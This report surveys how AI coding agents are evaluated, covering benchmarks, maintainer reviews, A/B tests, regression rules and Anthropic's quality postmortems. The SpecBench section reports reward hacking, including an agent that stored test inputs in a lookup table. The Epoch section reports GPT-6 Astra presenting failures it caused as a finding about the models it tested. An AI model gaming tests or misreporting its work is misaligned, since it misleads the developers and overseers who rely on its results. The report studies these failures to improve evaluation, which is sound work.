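About nine in ten tasks are estimated to take less than an hour. The estimates may be too low. When METR had engineers fix four of the tasks rated under 15 minutes, the fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. But four tasks is a small sample, and the engineers may not have known the projects. Even if every task took twice as long as estimated, 91% would still take under two hours.

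Bug fixes also make up 87% of the tasks, while 9% are feature requests and 4% are refactoring. Half of the tasks date from 2020 or earlier. Brand and Denain attribute the bias towards small fixes to how the suite's developers chose tasks. Merged changes that come with new tests tend to fix small, isolated bugs. The screening then removed reports that were too vague, which made the grading fairer but also excluded a kind of request that engineers often get.

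Cursor's users ask for larger jobs. According to Jain, the tasks in the third version of CursorBench involve about twice as many lines and files as those in the first. The newer tasks include investigating production logs, running long experiments and working in repositories that hold many projects. These tasks still fit into one session, but Jain expects most development work to shift within a year to agents that run for much longer.

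Some features that make a task easy are realistic, though. The Django username report, for example, included a working fix. The 2024 screening of one agent's successes treated such solutions in the task description as leaks, but Brand and Denain disagree, because many open-source projects ask people who report bugs to suggest a fix. Evaluators should keep the hints if they want to measure how well an agent handles real bug reports, and remove them if they want to know whether it can find a fix by itself.

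Brand and Denain wrote in 2025 that saturation of SWE-bench Verified would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium issues in Python repositories without help. The best scores are now above 80%, so that conclusion seems justified for the kind of project in the suite. It's less certain for a company's private code, which models haven't seen. When Chen and colleagues disguised the suite's projects, three models' scores fell by 6 to 11 points.

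### Features that work separately but fail together

Two short tests are enough to check Django's username fix. A larger program has many more ways to go wrong, because each feature has to work with the others. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of this a developer would miss by looking only at tests of single features.

In each of SpecBench's 30 tasks, the agent has to build a whole program. The reference solutions range from about 1,500 lines for a JSON parser to about 110,000 lines for an operating-system kernel. The agent gets a written specification and a set of visible tests, 59 on average, which it can use to improve its program over many steps. The evaluators then run other tests, 93 on average, that the agent never sees.

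The visible tests check each feature separately, and the hidden tests combine them. For a database, one visible test might join two tables, another might group rows, and a third might filter the groups. A hidden test does all three in one query. The specification already requires these combinations, and every reference solution passes both sets of tests, so a program that fully meets the specification should pass both as well.

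The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did much worse on the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues tried three methods of choosing which version of the program to improve next, and with each one Claude Code's pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests. Extra steps did not reliably close the gap.

The worst gaps came on large programs. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks with reference solutions under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test and failed every hidden one. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in code size, but size explains only about a fifth of the variation.

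Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what it was meant to measure. Some agents clearly did this, including one that wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that stored the test inputs in a lookup table. But an honest programmer who makes mistakes would also produce a gap. Suppose each feature passes its own visible test but fails 5% of the time when combined with other features. If these failures are independent, a hidden test that combines five features will pass only 77% of the time. Weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if many of the failures were ordinary mistakes.

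The result applies more directly to everyday use of agents than to SWE-bench scores. SWE-bench hides its tests, so an agent can't keep adjusting its code until they pass. A developer often gives the agent the project's tests and asks for code that passes them, as SpecBench does with its visible tests. For a large job, it makes sense to hold back some tests from the agent, especially ones that use several features at once.

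### Whether a maintainer would merge the patch

Even code that passes well-designed hidden tests may not get through code review. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) gives the best measurement of how often this happens. METR paid four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, to review 296 patches that AI agents wrote for 95 tasks. The agents used five models released in 2024 and 2025. The maintainers worked in GitHub, as they normally do, and METR did not tell them who or what had written each patch.

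The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches and accepted only 68% of them, although the projects had merged all 47. METR therefore divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

The five models made 475 attempts, and 265 of them, or 56%, passed the tests. The maintainers would have merged the patches from about 21% of all attempts. That is roughly 37% of the agents' passing patches, compared with 68% of the human patches. After the adjustment, the 21% rises to a little over 30%.

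The adjustment is reasonable but imperfect. The maintainers may have rejected old human patches because the projects' standards had changed, or because they could not run the usual automated checks. Each agent also had only one attempt, while human contributors usually get comments on a first draft and revise it. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models are incapable of writing acceptable code, and it expects that better prompts could fix many of the problems.

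The review was lenient towards the agents in two other ways. METR deleted leftover debugging files, so the three scratch scripts that System A left in Django would not have counted against it. METR also told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which they might normally have asked a contributor to add.

The maintainers rejected passing patches for three main reasons: some didn't properly fix the problem, some broke other code, and some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Patches of the first two kinds are false passes, which better tests could catch. Code quality is harder to test, and models with similar scores can differ on it. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of the 95 tasks, Claude Opus 4 on 60 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality than the Claude models.

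METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one that maintainers would reject. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 failing patches from 27 tasks, and they accepted a failing patch on only one task. OpenAI's audit found unfair tests in more than half of the tasks that o3 could not reliably solve. Both findings can be true, because a correct patch can fail an unfair test and still be too badly written to merge. METR's models were also mostly weaker than today's, so more of their failures were probably due to faulty patches rather than unfair tests.

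It isn't clear whether the gap is growing or shrinking. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted merge rates, but the standard error was 5.5 points. When METR kept only the models that were the best available at release, the difference was smaller and far from significant. For scikit-learn, adjusted merge rates rose faster than test scores. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do considerably better or worse than these figures suggest.

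METR had found in early 2025 that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, even though the best models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified. The later study makes that result a little less surprising, because developers still have to spend time on a patch that passes the tests but needs rewriting.

A suite can also build maintainers' judgment into its grading, as FrontierCode does with its rubrics. AI Beat (2026) reports that more than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours each constructing its tasks, which test whether a maintainer would merge the code. The rubrics can be reused, so the maintainers don't have to return to judge each new model. But METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had accepted, so a rubric written by one maintainer may partly reflect that person's taste. FrontierCode should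 limit this problem by separating essential requirements from lesser points of quality.

### Models with similar scores can do different work

Many readers compare models by a single number that combines several benchmarks, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) compared six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, with people grading the results. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on the index, but Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's tasks, 17 points below Fable. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task.

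In an earlier round in October, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and about the same background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

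According to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both satisfied an average of 65% of the rubric items in that round, but Epoch would have rejected or revised all of the work if an employee had submitted it. The score also doesn't mean the models could save 65% of the labor, since the items they missed may be the hardest ones.

In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A person checking its work would have to notice the mistake, rerun the experiment and rewrite the conclusion, and a few missed rubric items don't show how much work that is.

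The November result is a useful warning about indexes but weaker evidence about coding suites, because most of Epoch's tasks aren't programming. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work requiring judgment. The index also mixes software benchmarks with others. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on the software part. A buyer choosing a coding agent by the overall figure alone would have picked the model with the lower software score.

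The 17-point gap between the two models is probably too large to be luck alone. If the gap has a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks, its average over 11 tasks has a standard error of about 6 points. A 17-point gap would then be statistically significant, but with so few tasks, a gap of 5 or 10 points would not. The result also depends on one organization's standards.

The choice of tasks may also help explain why no model met the standard on any of them. Hong and colleagues had already removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch drops each task that models master, much as mastered tasks are moved from a capability suite to a regression suite, the rest will always be tasks they fail. In November, Hong also found that two Claude models reached the level of a contractor,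 though not an employee, at analyzing a data center, so a model can be useful for part of a job while failing the whole evaluation.

### Cursor's claim for its private suite

Cursor can compare its suite's results with how the models perform for developers. Jain claims that CursorBench rankings match the company's measures of user experience more closely than public benchmark rankings do. CursorBench also separates leading models more clearly. Jain notes that a small model such as Claude Haiku can equal or beat GPT-5 on some public suites, although developers find the models clearly different in practice.

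The claim is plausible, since the tasks are real requests from Cursor's engineers. Cursor also has good reason to want an accurate suite, because it would lose customers if it chose a bad model.

Outsiders can't check the claim, however, because the tasks and user data are private and Jain gives no figure for the agreement. The comparison also covers only a few models. Suppose there were five, and CursorBench ranked them in the same order as the user measures, while a public suite swapped two adjacent models. CursorBench would agree better, but if those two models were only a point or two apart, another run could reverse their order.

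A wider spread of scores doesn't prove that they are accurate, because a faulty grader that favors one model's style could also produce it. The spread is useful only if it matches something else, such as the user measures, and is large compared with the variation between runs.

Cursor also has a commercial interest in CursorBench and in its own model, Composer. Less obviously, the benchmark scores and the user responses they are compared with both come from Cursor's product. A model that works badly with Cursor's tools will probably do poorly on CursorBench and annoy Cursor's users, so the two measures will agree even if the model is excellent elsewhere. The rankings therefore suit Cursor's need to choose models for its customers, but they are less informative for a team that uses Claude Code or OpenCode.

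Cursor runs experiments with its users in addition to CursorBench, partly because an agent's work sometimes passes the grader but feels worse to the developer.

### What outsiders can do with a public suite

Researchers could gather much of the evidence against public suites because the suites are public. Brand and Denain could count bug fixes and changed lines because anyone can read the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. METR could ask maintainers about agents' patches because the projects are open and Epoch AI had already run the models. CursorBench is not public, so nobody outside Cursor can check it in these ways.

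Public suites also let different teams test the same model and compare results. When Anthropic couldn't reproduce the official Terminal-Bench scores, it discovered how strongly memory limits affect them. Other teams can't check a score that a company reports on its own private suite, and a customer can't tell whether a five-point rise came from a better model, easier tasks or looser grading.

Cursor has good reason to keep CursorBench private, since the answers to public tasks leak. But it could make its claim easier to check without releasing any tasks, by publishing each model's CursorBench score next to the model's results on the user measures, with margins of error for both.

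## How developers test changes to prompts and tools

A developer who rewords an agent's prompt or gives it a new tool has to compare the new version with the old one directly, because no leaderboard shows which is better. One of the best-documented examples involves a search tool that Cursor added to its agent.

Coding agents usually search code with grep, a program that finds exact text or patterns. Semantic search finds code by its meaning, so an agent can ask "where do we handle authentication?" without knowing the names of the relevant functions. *Improving agent with semantic search*, by Heule, Jia and Jain, reports tests of Cursor's semantic search tool on fixed questions and on Cursor's customers. The table shows all the steps that a change like this can go through, including steps that Cursor hasn't described for this tool.

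| Step | Decision it informs |
|---|---|
| State a hypothesis | Which tasks to test, and what result would count against the idea |
| Run the agent with and without the tool on the same tasks | Whether the idea deserves more work |
| Read the transcripts of tasks whose results changed | Whether the tool caused the change, and what to fix in it |
| Run the regression suite | Whether the new version is safe to try on some users |
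| Run an A/B test | Whether all users should get it |
| Monitor it after release | Whether to repair or withdraw it |

### From a hypothesis to a comparison

A useful hypothesis specifies where the tool should help. According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent works faster with semantic code search* (2026), a similar tool helps when the agent doesn't know the exact names to search for. In the Django username bug, the report's title includes `UsernameValidator`, so the agent can simply grep for it. A suite of such reports would show little benefit from semantic search, even if the tool helped people who ask vaguer questions.

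Cursor tested its semantic search tool on a separate suite, Cursor Context Bench, which asks for information from codebases and has known correct answers. It ran the most-used models in its product with and without the tool. The tool raised accuracy by 12.5% on average, and by 6.5% to 23.5% depending on the model. Heule and colleagues don't specify whether these figures are percentage points or relative increases. If accuracy was 60% without the tool, a 12.5% gain could mean 67.5% or 72.5%. Either way, every model improved, so the average doesn't depend on one unusual model.

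The range is a good reason to test each model separately. Models also differ in how they edit files. Heule and Katz report in *Continually improving our agent harness* that OpenAI trains its models to use patches, while Anthropic trains its models to replace one string of text with another. Models from either company can use both tools but make more mistakes with the unfamiliar one. A team that tested a new editing tool on only one company's models could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the others.

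Cursor also removed semantic search from its agent in an experiment on live traffic. Jain says this showed where the tool mattered most, such as in answering questions about larger codebases. However, removing a tool can exaggerate its value, because developers may have written the rest of the prompt assuming the agent has it.

### Reading the transcripts that changed

If a score rises after a change, the next step is to find the tasks that the agent newly solves or newly fails. Many of these will have changed by chance. In the imaginary suite from earlier, two runs of the same agent gave different results on about 125 of 500 tasks. It's best to run each version several times and first examine the tasks where the pass rate changed most.

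For a search tool, the developer checks whether the agent called it, whether the results led the agent to a file it had previously missed, and whether the fix was in that file. If the agent never called the tool in the newly successful trials, the gain probably has another cause. If newly failed trials contain long lists of irrelevant search results, the developer may be able to keep the tool and improve how it ranks results.

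Anthropic doesn't trust a score until someone has examined the evaluation and read some transcripts. Transcripts can also reveal problems that the score doesn't show. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) describes how staff reading transcripts of their own work found requests that contained both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". The instructions came from different places, including the system prompt (the standing instructions that the harness sends to the model) and the user. Claude could usually work out what the user wanted, so a test of the final code would often have passed, but Claude had to think more to resolve the contradiction.

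### Tests of single behaviors

Anthropic at first relied on feedback from employees and outside users to develop Claude Code, and added evaluations later. It tested for conciseness and file edits first, then for over-engineering, which means writing more elaborate code than the request calls for. This order is sensible because software can count the words in an answer or check whether an edit changed the right lines, while recognizing over-engineered code takes judgment and so probably requires a model grader or a person.

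Developers disagree about when to start writing such tests. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026), which describes Google's approach, says that evaluations make little sense until an agent is good enough to help develop its own code. Anthropic's guide recommends starting earlier, because a team that waits has to infer its success criteria from a live product. Anthropic's development of Claude Code was closer to Google's advice.

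Mullen and Gunderman recommend testing intermediate behavior, with each test checking one observable action. In their example, the prompt is a question about the weather in Mountain View, California, and the test passes if the agent calls its web search tool. Other tests might check that the agent asks a question when a request is too vague, or that it runs a validator after changing a build file. When the score on a large benchmark drops, these tests can help the developer identify which behavior changed.

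The weather test is a fair exception to Anthropic's advice to grade the result and not the steps, because an agent can't know today's weather without looking it up. Mullen and Gunderman limit strict checks to simple tasks with one best solution. For complex tasks, they prefer a looser check of whether the agent solved the problem safely.

Even on a complex task, a team may want to know that an agent skipped a step. System A, for example, submitted its username fix without running Django's tests, and its next untested fix might be wrong. A behavior test can record the skipped step and help the developer improve the prompt without counting the username task as a failure.

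Bad work can also pass behavior tests. An agent that searches for the weather and then reports the wrong temperature would pass Google's example test. Mullen and Gunderman suggest letting a model reword its own prompt until a failing test passes, using the other tests to check that the new wording breaks nothing else. The model could succeed by adding an instruction to search for everything, unless the suite also includes questions it should answer from memory, as Anthropic's web search suite does.

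### A release rule that allows for chance

A regression suite contains tasks the agent already solves reliably, but requiring every task to pass before each release can still block an agent that hasn't changed. Suppose there are 100 tasks and the agent passes each one 99% of the time, independently of the others. It would pass all of them in 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, of runs, so the rule would block the release in the other 63%.

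The team could rerun each failed task once and accept a pass on the second attempt. This would let an unchanged agent through 99% of the time, but it would also let through most agents that had become slightly worse at everything.

A better rule is to run every task five times, for 500 trials in total, and block a release if more than 10 trials fail or if any one task fails at least three of its five trials. An unchanged agent fails about 5 of the 500. The table shows how often each rule blocks each of three agents: an unchanged agent, one that can no longer solve one of the tasks, and one whose pass rate has fallen from 99% to 97% on every task.

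| Rule for blocking a release | Unchanged agent | One task broken | All tasks down to 97% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any failure in one run | 63% | 100% | 95% |
| Any task that fails, then fails again on a rerun | 1% | 100% | 9% |
| More than 10 failures in 500 trials | 1.3% | 38% | 89% |
| Any task that fails at least 3 of 5 trials | 0.1% | 100% | 3% |
| Either of the two five-trial rules | 1.4% | 100% | 89% |

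The limit on total failures catches a small decline across many tasks, and the per-task limit catches a task that breaks completely. Some changes would still get through. For example, a task whose pass rate fell from 99% to 50% would stay within the per-task limit half the time.

These figures assume that the team knows the usual pass rate is 99%. That rate is uncertain, and it can drop for reasons unrelated to the change, such as a slow server or an updated library. The team should therefore run the current and new versions side by side and compare them, preferably with a paired test. If each version gets 500 trials, the team might block the new one when it has at least seven more failures than the current one. This would block an unchanged agent about 2% of the time and catch the fall to 97% about 79% of the time. The 79% is lower than the 89% in the table because the current version's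 failures also vary by chance.

Comparing each version only with the previous one can miss a slow decline. If ten releases each lower the pass rate by 0.3 points, most will probably pass the comparison with the previous version, but the pass rate will have fallen by 3 points in total. Mullen and Gunderman recommend running evaluations in batches and tracking the combined pass rate over time, instead of blocking a code change because of one noisy run. A team can also keep an old version as a fixed baseline and rerun it occasionally.

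### Trying the change on real users

In an A/B test, developers randomly assign users to different versions and compare the results. In Cursor's test of semantic search, both groups used the same model, but only one group's agent had the search tool. Users with the tool kept 0.3% more of the agent's code, and 2.6% more in codebases with at least 1,000 files. Without the tool, follow-up requests from dissatisfied users were 2.2% more common.

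These effects are much smaller than the 12.5% gain in the offline test. Heule and colleagues explain that the A/B test covered all requests, many of which need no search. Codebase size also matters. If semantic search made no difference in smaller codebases, the two retention figures would imply that large codebases supplied only about 12% of the code.

Detecting such a small effect takes a very large experiment. Suppose users keep 80% of the agent's changes, they keep or discard each change as a whole, and the 0.3% gain is in percentage points. An experiment would then need about 280,000 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain. For a 2.6-point gain, it would need about 3,700. Both figures are too low if a user who keeps one change is more likely to keep others. Cursor may have enough users for an experiment as large as the first, but most teams don't.

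Heule and colleagues don't report the size of the experiment or any margins of error, so it's hard to know how much of the 0.3% might be chance. The result for large codebases is more convincing, partly because the effect is larger and partly because a search tool is likely to help there. GitHub reports, without describing the test, that its own semantic search tool made tasks 2% faster with no change in quality. How much semantic search helps probably depends on how well the agent could already find code.

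Cursor uses several measures in its A/B tests because each one can be misleading. One is the Keep Rate, the share of the agent's code that is still in the user's codebase after fixed periods. Another uses a language model to read the user's next message. The agent probably did its job if the user moves on to another feature, and probably didn't if the user pastes a stack trace, the error report from a crashed program.

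| Measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Keep Rate | Faulty code that nobody has noticed, and good code that users removed because their plans changed |
| User's next message | Users who give up without complaining, and bugs that appear days later |
| Speed, tokens and number of tool calls | Whether the agent did the work well |
| Tool error rate | Searches that run correctly but return the wrong files |

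Jain says that Cursor looks for consistent movement across its measures rather than optimizing any single one. This is good practice, but all the measures can mislead at the same time. An agent that made only small, safe edits and left the hard parts to the user might be fast, make few tool errors and have a high Keep Rate. Some users would move on to the next part of the job without complaining, so the model that classifies their messages would label them satisfied.

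A/B tests can also lead developers to drop a change that seemed promising. Cursor's agent summarizes long conversations to save space, and Heule and Katz describe an experiment that used a more expensive model to write the summaries. This made a negligible difference to the agent's quality, so Cursor shelved the idea. The experiment doesn't prove that better summaries have no value, because a benefit limited to very long conversations would be hard to see in an average over all users. But the decision still seems reasonable, since Cursor would have paid more for little or no measured benefit.

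Developers usually run A/B tests late in the process because they are slow and expose users to the new version. Anthropic's guide says an A/B test can take days or weeks to reach a clear result, and gives little information about why a measure changed unless the team can read the transcripts. With offline tests, developers can reject bad ideas in hours, before any customer encounters them.

### Watching for errors after release

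After a release, Cursor monitors how often the agent's tool calls fail. It treats every unknown error as a bug in the harness and sends an alert when the rate of unknown errors for any tool exceeds a fixed threshold. Other errors are expected, such as an attempt to read a file that doesn't exist. Cursor sorts these by cause, including invalid arguments, conflicts between what the model expects and what is there, and outages at outside services.

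An expected error can still indicate a bug. If a grep search times out, the tool may be slow, or the model may have written an inefficient query for a huge codebase. Cursor therefore sends an alert when expected errors rise well above their usual rate. It calculates that rate separately for each tool and each model, because models differ in how often they make mistakes with a particular tool.

Heule and Katz report that a concentrated effort cut unexpected tool errors by a factor of ten, and that every tool now works at least 99% of the time and many work 99.9% of the time. A session of 100 tool calls has a 63% chance of at least one failure if each call is 99% reliable, but only a 10% chance if each is 99.9% reliable. The agent can often recover from a failure, but the error message stays in the conversation, where it wastes tokens and can lead to worse decisions later.

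### Drops in quality that the suites missed

Anthropic has published two accounts of problems that users noticed before its own tests did. The first, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, came out in September 2025 and describes three infrastructure bugs:

- A routing error sent some requests to servers set up for much longer conversations. It began on August 5 with 0.8% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4. A change in how Anthropic spread the load between servers made it worse, and at the peak it affected 16%.
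- A faulty configuration sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code.
- A compiler bug sometimes made the software drop the most likely next token. It appeared and disappeared depending on unrelated details, such as whether debugging tools were on.

About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Some had many, because later requests in an exchange tended to go to the same server as earlier ones. An average over all trials would hide much of this damage. Suppose 16% of an evaluation's trials had gone to the wrong servers, and their success rate had dropped from 75% to 65% as a result. The overall score would have fallen by 1.6 points, less than half the smallest gap that single runs on 500 tasks can usually detect.

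Anthropic gives several reasons why it took so long to find the bugs. Its evaluations didn't show the decline because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and the company had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. The bugs also caused different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones. It also said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers, where they could catch a routing error that a separate test setup would miss.

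The second account, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, appeared in April 2026 after weeks of complaints. This time three changes to the product caused the problems, and the tests failed in a different way for each change.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort setting from high to medium because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed frozen. Its evaluations had correctly shown that medium effort was much faster and slightly less capable. But Anthropic misjudged what users would prefer, and it reversed the change on April 7 after they complained. Offline scores can't show whether users will accept a loss of ability in return for speed.

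On March 26, Anthropic released a change that was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once when a user resumed a session after more than an hour. A bug made it delete reasoning again on every later turn, so Claude lost the reasons for its earlier actions and repeated itself. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's staff. A typical evaluation would be unlikely to catch the bug, because the agent works through each task without an hour's break. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

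The third change was an instruction in the system prompt. The new model Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write too much, so Anthropic told it to use at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in its final answer, unless the task required more. Several weeks of internal testing showed no decline, and Anthropic released the change on April 16. After users complained, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations while removing lines from the prompt one at a time. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6, and the company removed the instruction on April 20.

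A 3% drop on one of several evaluations could be due to chance, though it is more believable because both models showed it. Removing the instruction had little downside, so Anthropic didn't need strong evidence. The case also shows a danger of testing behaviors separately. The instruction would have raised scores on a suite that measures concision, and only a test of coding ability could reveal the harm to coding.

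Anthropic said it would now run a broad suite on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and keep testing the effect of individual lines. It will test changes that might reduce the model's ability for longer and release them gradually. More employees will use the same version of Claude Code as the public, because internal versions had helped hide the reasoning bug. Anthropic also retested its automated code reviewer on the code that had introduced the bug. With access to all the relevant repositories, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

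Both accounts come from Anthropic, whose product was at fault, and outsiders can't check most of the details. The company told Fortune (2026) that it had fully documented the causes, and it rejected the criticism that it hadn't been open with users. The accounts do include embarrassing details. For example, Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but didn't remove the last of the three changes until April 20.

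In July 2026 Anthropic made a much larger change, removing more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. Many of the deleted rules had prevented mistakes by older models but hindered newer ones. One told Claude to write no comments by default, which was wrong for users who wanted them and for some very complex code. Anthropic replaced it with an instruction to match the style of the surrounding code. Anthropic reports "no measurable loss" on its coding evaluations. It doesn't specify how small a loss they could have detected, and its first tests of the 25-word limit had also found no loss.

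## How developers decide whether to adopt a new model

Cursor tested semantic search by comparing two versions of its agent that differed in a single tool. A new model is harder to judge because developers have fitted the agent's prompts and tools to the old model's behavior. Changing only the model can therefore make the new one look worse than it is, but adjusting the prompts and tools for the new model alone gives it an advantage. Anthropic's *Evals for AI Agents* (2026), an advertisement for an online seminar, claims that most teams shipping agents can't tell whether a new model improves their product.

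### Harnesses tuned to another model

In *VERSE*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured how much this tuning still helps after a change of model. They had a language model repeatedly rewrite the harness of an agent that ran on a small model. They then used ten of the rewritten harnesses, without further changes, with two other models. On bug-fixing tasks that the tuning had not used, the average benefit to the new models was close to zero.

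One harness did help, raising the score of Qwen3-Coder-480B from 13.9% to 21.0%. In the original harness, Qwen made all its edits through shell commands. On all eight newly solved tasks, faulty quoting in those commands had kept the edit from reaching the file. The tuned harness avoided this with a separate editing tool. Wang and colleagues suggest that a fix carries over to other models when it corrects a mistake many models make, rather than a quirk of one model.

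Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Agentic Harness Engineering*. They tuned a harness for GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and it raised the scores of three other companies' models by 5.1 to 10.1 points. But they measured those gains on the same 89 tasks they had used for tuning, and on SWE-bench Verified the harness raised GPT-5.4's own score only from 75.2% to 75.6%. Some of the other models' gains may therefore have come from fitting the harness to Terminal-Bench.

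Their figures also show how uneven tuning can reverse a comparison:

| Harness | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Original for both | 51.7% | 56.2% |
| Tuned for DeepSeek only | 61.8% | 56.2% |
| Tuned for both | 61.8% | 62.5% |

With 89 tasks, the gaps between the two models could be due to chance. But while Qwen leads slightly when both models use the same harness, a team that gave only DeepSeek the better harness would see DeepSeek lead by 5.6 points.

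A team deciding what to ship should compare each model in the best harness it can build for it. The old model has usually had months of tuning already, so some tuning for the new one is fair. The team should keep some tasks out of the tuning and use them for the final comparison. It should also try the old model in the revised harness, because a change like Qwen's editing tool may help both models, which would give the team part of the gain without switching.

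### How Cursor prepares for a new model

When Cursor gets early access to a model, it starts with the harness of the most similar model it already supports. It runs its offline suite to find where the new model goes wrong, has employees use the model and report problems, changes the harness, and repeats these steps until the model and harness together seem good enough to release. Heule and Katz say this takes weeks. Anthropic's guide says that teams with evaluations can upgrade in days while teams without them need weeks of testing, but the estimate of days probably applies to teams that need a few prompt changes, not to those trying to get the most out of every model.

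The choice of starting harness matters for file editing. Cursor gives each model the edit format it was trained on, patches for OpenAI's models and string replacement for Anthropic's, because an unfamiliar format requires extra reasoning and causes mistakes. Models edit files differently even in the same harness. In *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 often used the harness's editing tool, while GPT-5.5 almost never did and relied mainly on short Python scripts.

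Other adjustments are harder to predict. When Cursor adapted its harness to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it removed all instructions about talking to the user during a task, because Codex models could not do so until they had finished, and the model's final code improved. An instruction to conserve tokens backfired because the model sometimes abandoned large tasks to avoid wasting tokens.

Cursor also found that GPT-5-Codex did 30% worse on CursorBench if the harness discarded the model's reasoning between tool calls. OpenAI had measured a loss of only 3% from the same change for GPT-5 on SWE-bench. A team whose harness discarded old reasoning might have noticed little harm with GPT-5 and then concluded that GPT-5-Codex was a poor model.

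The tests may need changes too. According to AI Engineer, a conference speaker warned that a test requiring a particular tool call can become invalid when a team replaces the model or harness.

### A score that looked too good

Claude Fable 5 set a record on CursorBench, scoring 72.9% at its maximum effort setting. FeedBagel's *CursorBench 3.1* reports that this was on version 3.1 of the suite, at an average cost of $18.02 per task. The score made Cursor's team suspicious. Nate Schmidt, the engineer in charge of the comparison, told Anthropic that "either the model's very smart, or the model is cheating".

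The team read transcripts of the hardest tasks, where the request is short but the underlying problem involves the whole system. The model had solved problems that no earlier model had, and with fewer operations, so the team concluded that the score was real. Some CursorBench tasks also contain a false lead. In one, the user blames the wrong module, and the model has to question that assumption.

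Schmidt also tried a personal test, a one-line request to build a rocket in a space-flight simulator and land it on the moon. Claude Opus had worked on it for 12 to 16 hours without success. Fable first flew a mission into orbit to collect data, used the data to plan the next flights, and landed after a couple of hours. One trial of each model is weak evidence of how often either would succeed, but the transcript shows a difference in planning that a pass-or-fail result would not.

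The account appears on Anthropic's website as a customer story, and Anthropic had little reason to publish an unfavorable one. It doesn't specify how many transcripts the team read or what would have counted as cheating. Its description of Cursor as an unusually neutral judge is also doubtful. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor's own Composer 2.5 did better on CursorBench than on independent benchmarks. In June 2026, the newsletter *Zhipu's GLM-5.2 is the new top open model* reported that SpaceX, whose AI business develops the competing Grok models, was buying Cursor. These interests give Cursor no obvious reason to exaggerate Fable's ability, but they matter to anyone who uses CursorBench to choose between Fable, Composer and Grok.

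### Two misleading comparisons

Qodo, a startup that makes code-review software, was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5. Qodo's evaluation suite gave a model one attempt at each short coding problem, but the new model had improved mostly on longer and more complex work. Anthropic reports that Qodo then built a suite in which the model works as an agent, which showed the progress much more clearly. Better prompts would not have helped with the original suite, because its tasks did not test what the new model did better.

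Marius Buleandra, of Anthropic's Applied AI team, had the opposite problem. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, based on Buleandra's talk, describes a test of a data analysis agent. A newer model scored nine points higher than its predecessor, and Buleandra was about to report the gain to Anthropic's researchers.

In the transcripts, the newer model tended to add LIMIT, which caps the number of rows returned, to its database queries. This happened to avoid a defect in the harness. After Buleandra fixed the defect, much of the gain disappeared. Arize doesn't explain the defect, but a harness that failed on very large results would have this effect.

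The nine points were not simply an error, because customers would have benefited from the new model's habit if the product had the same defect. But repairing the harness would have given them much of the same benefit without a new model. When a new model scores higher, it's therefore worth reading its successes and also checking why the old model failed on the tasks whose results changed.

### The cost of a solved task

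The model with the highest score may not be worth its price. Cursor's *Spend less and ship more with your models* reports that on CursorBench 3.2, Fable 5 scored 70.5% at $17.32 per task and Claude Opus 5 scored 70.0% at $8.23. Fable 5 cost about twice as much for a half-point lead that could easily be due to chance.

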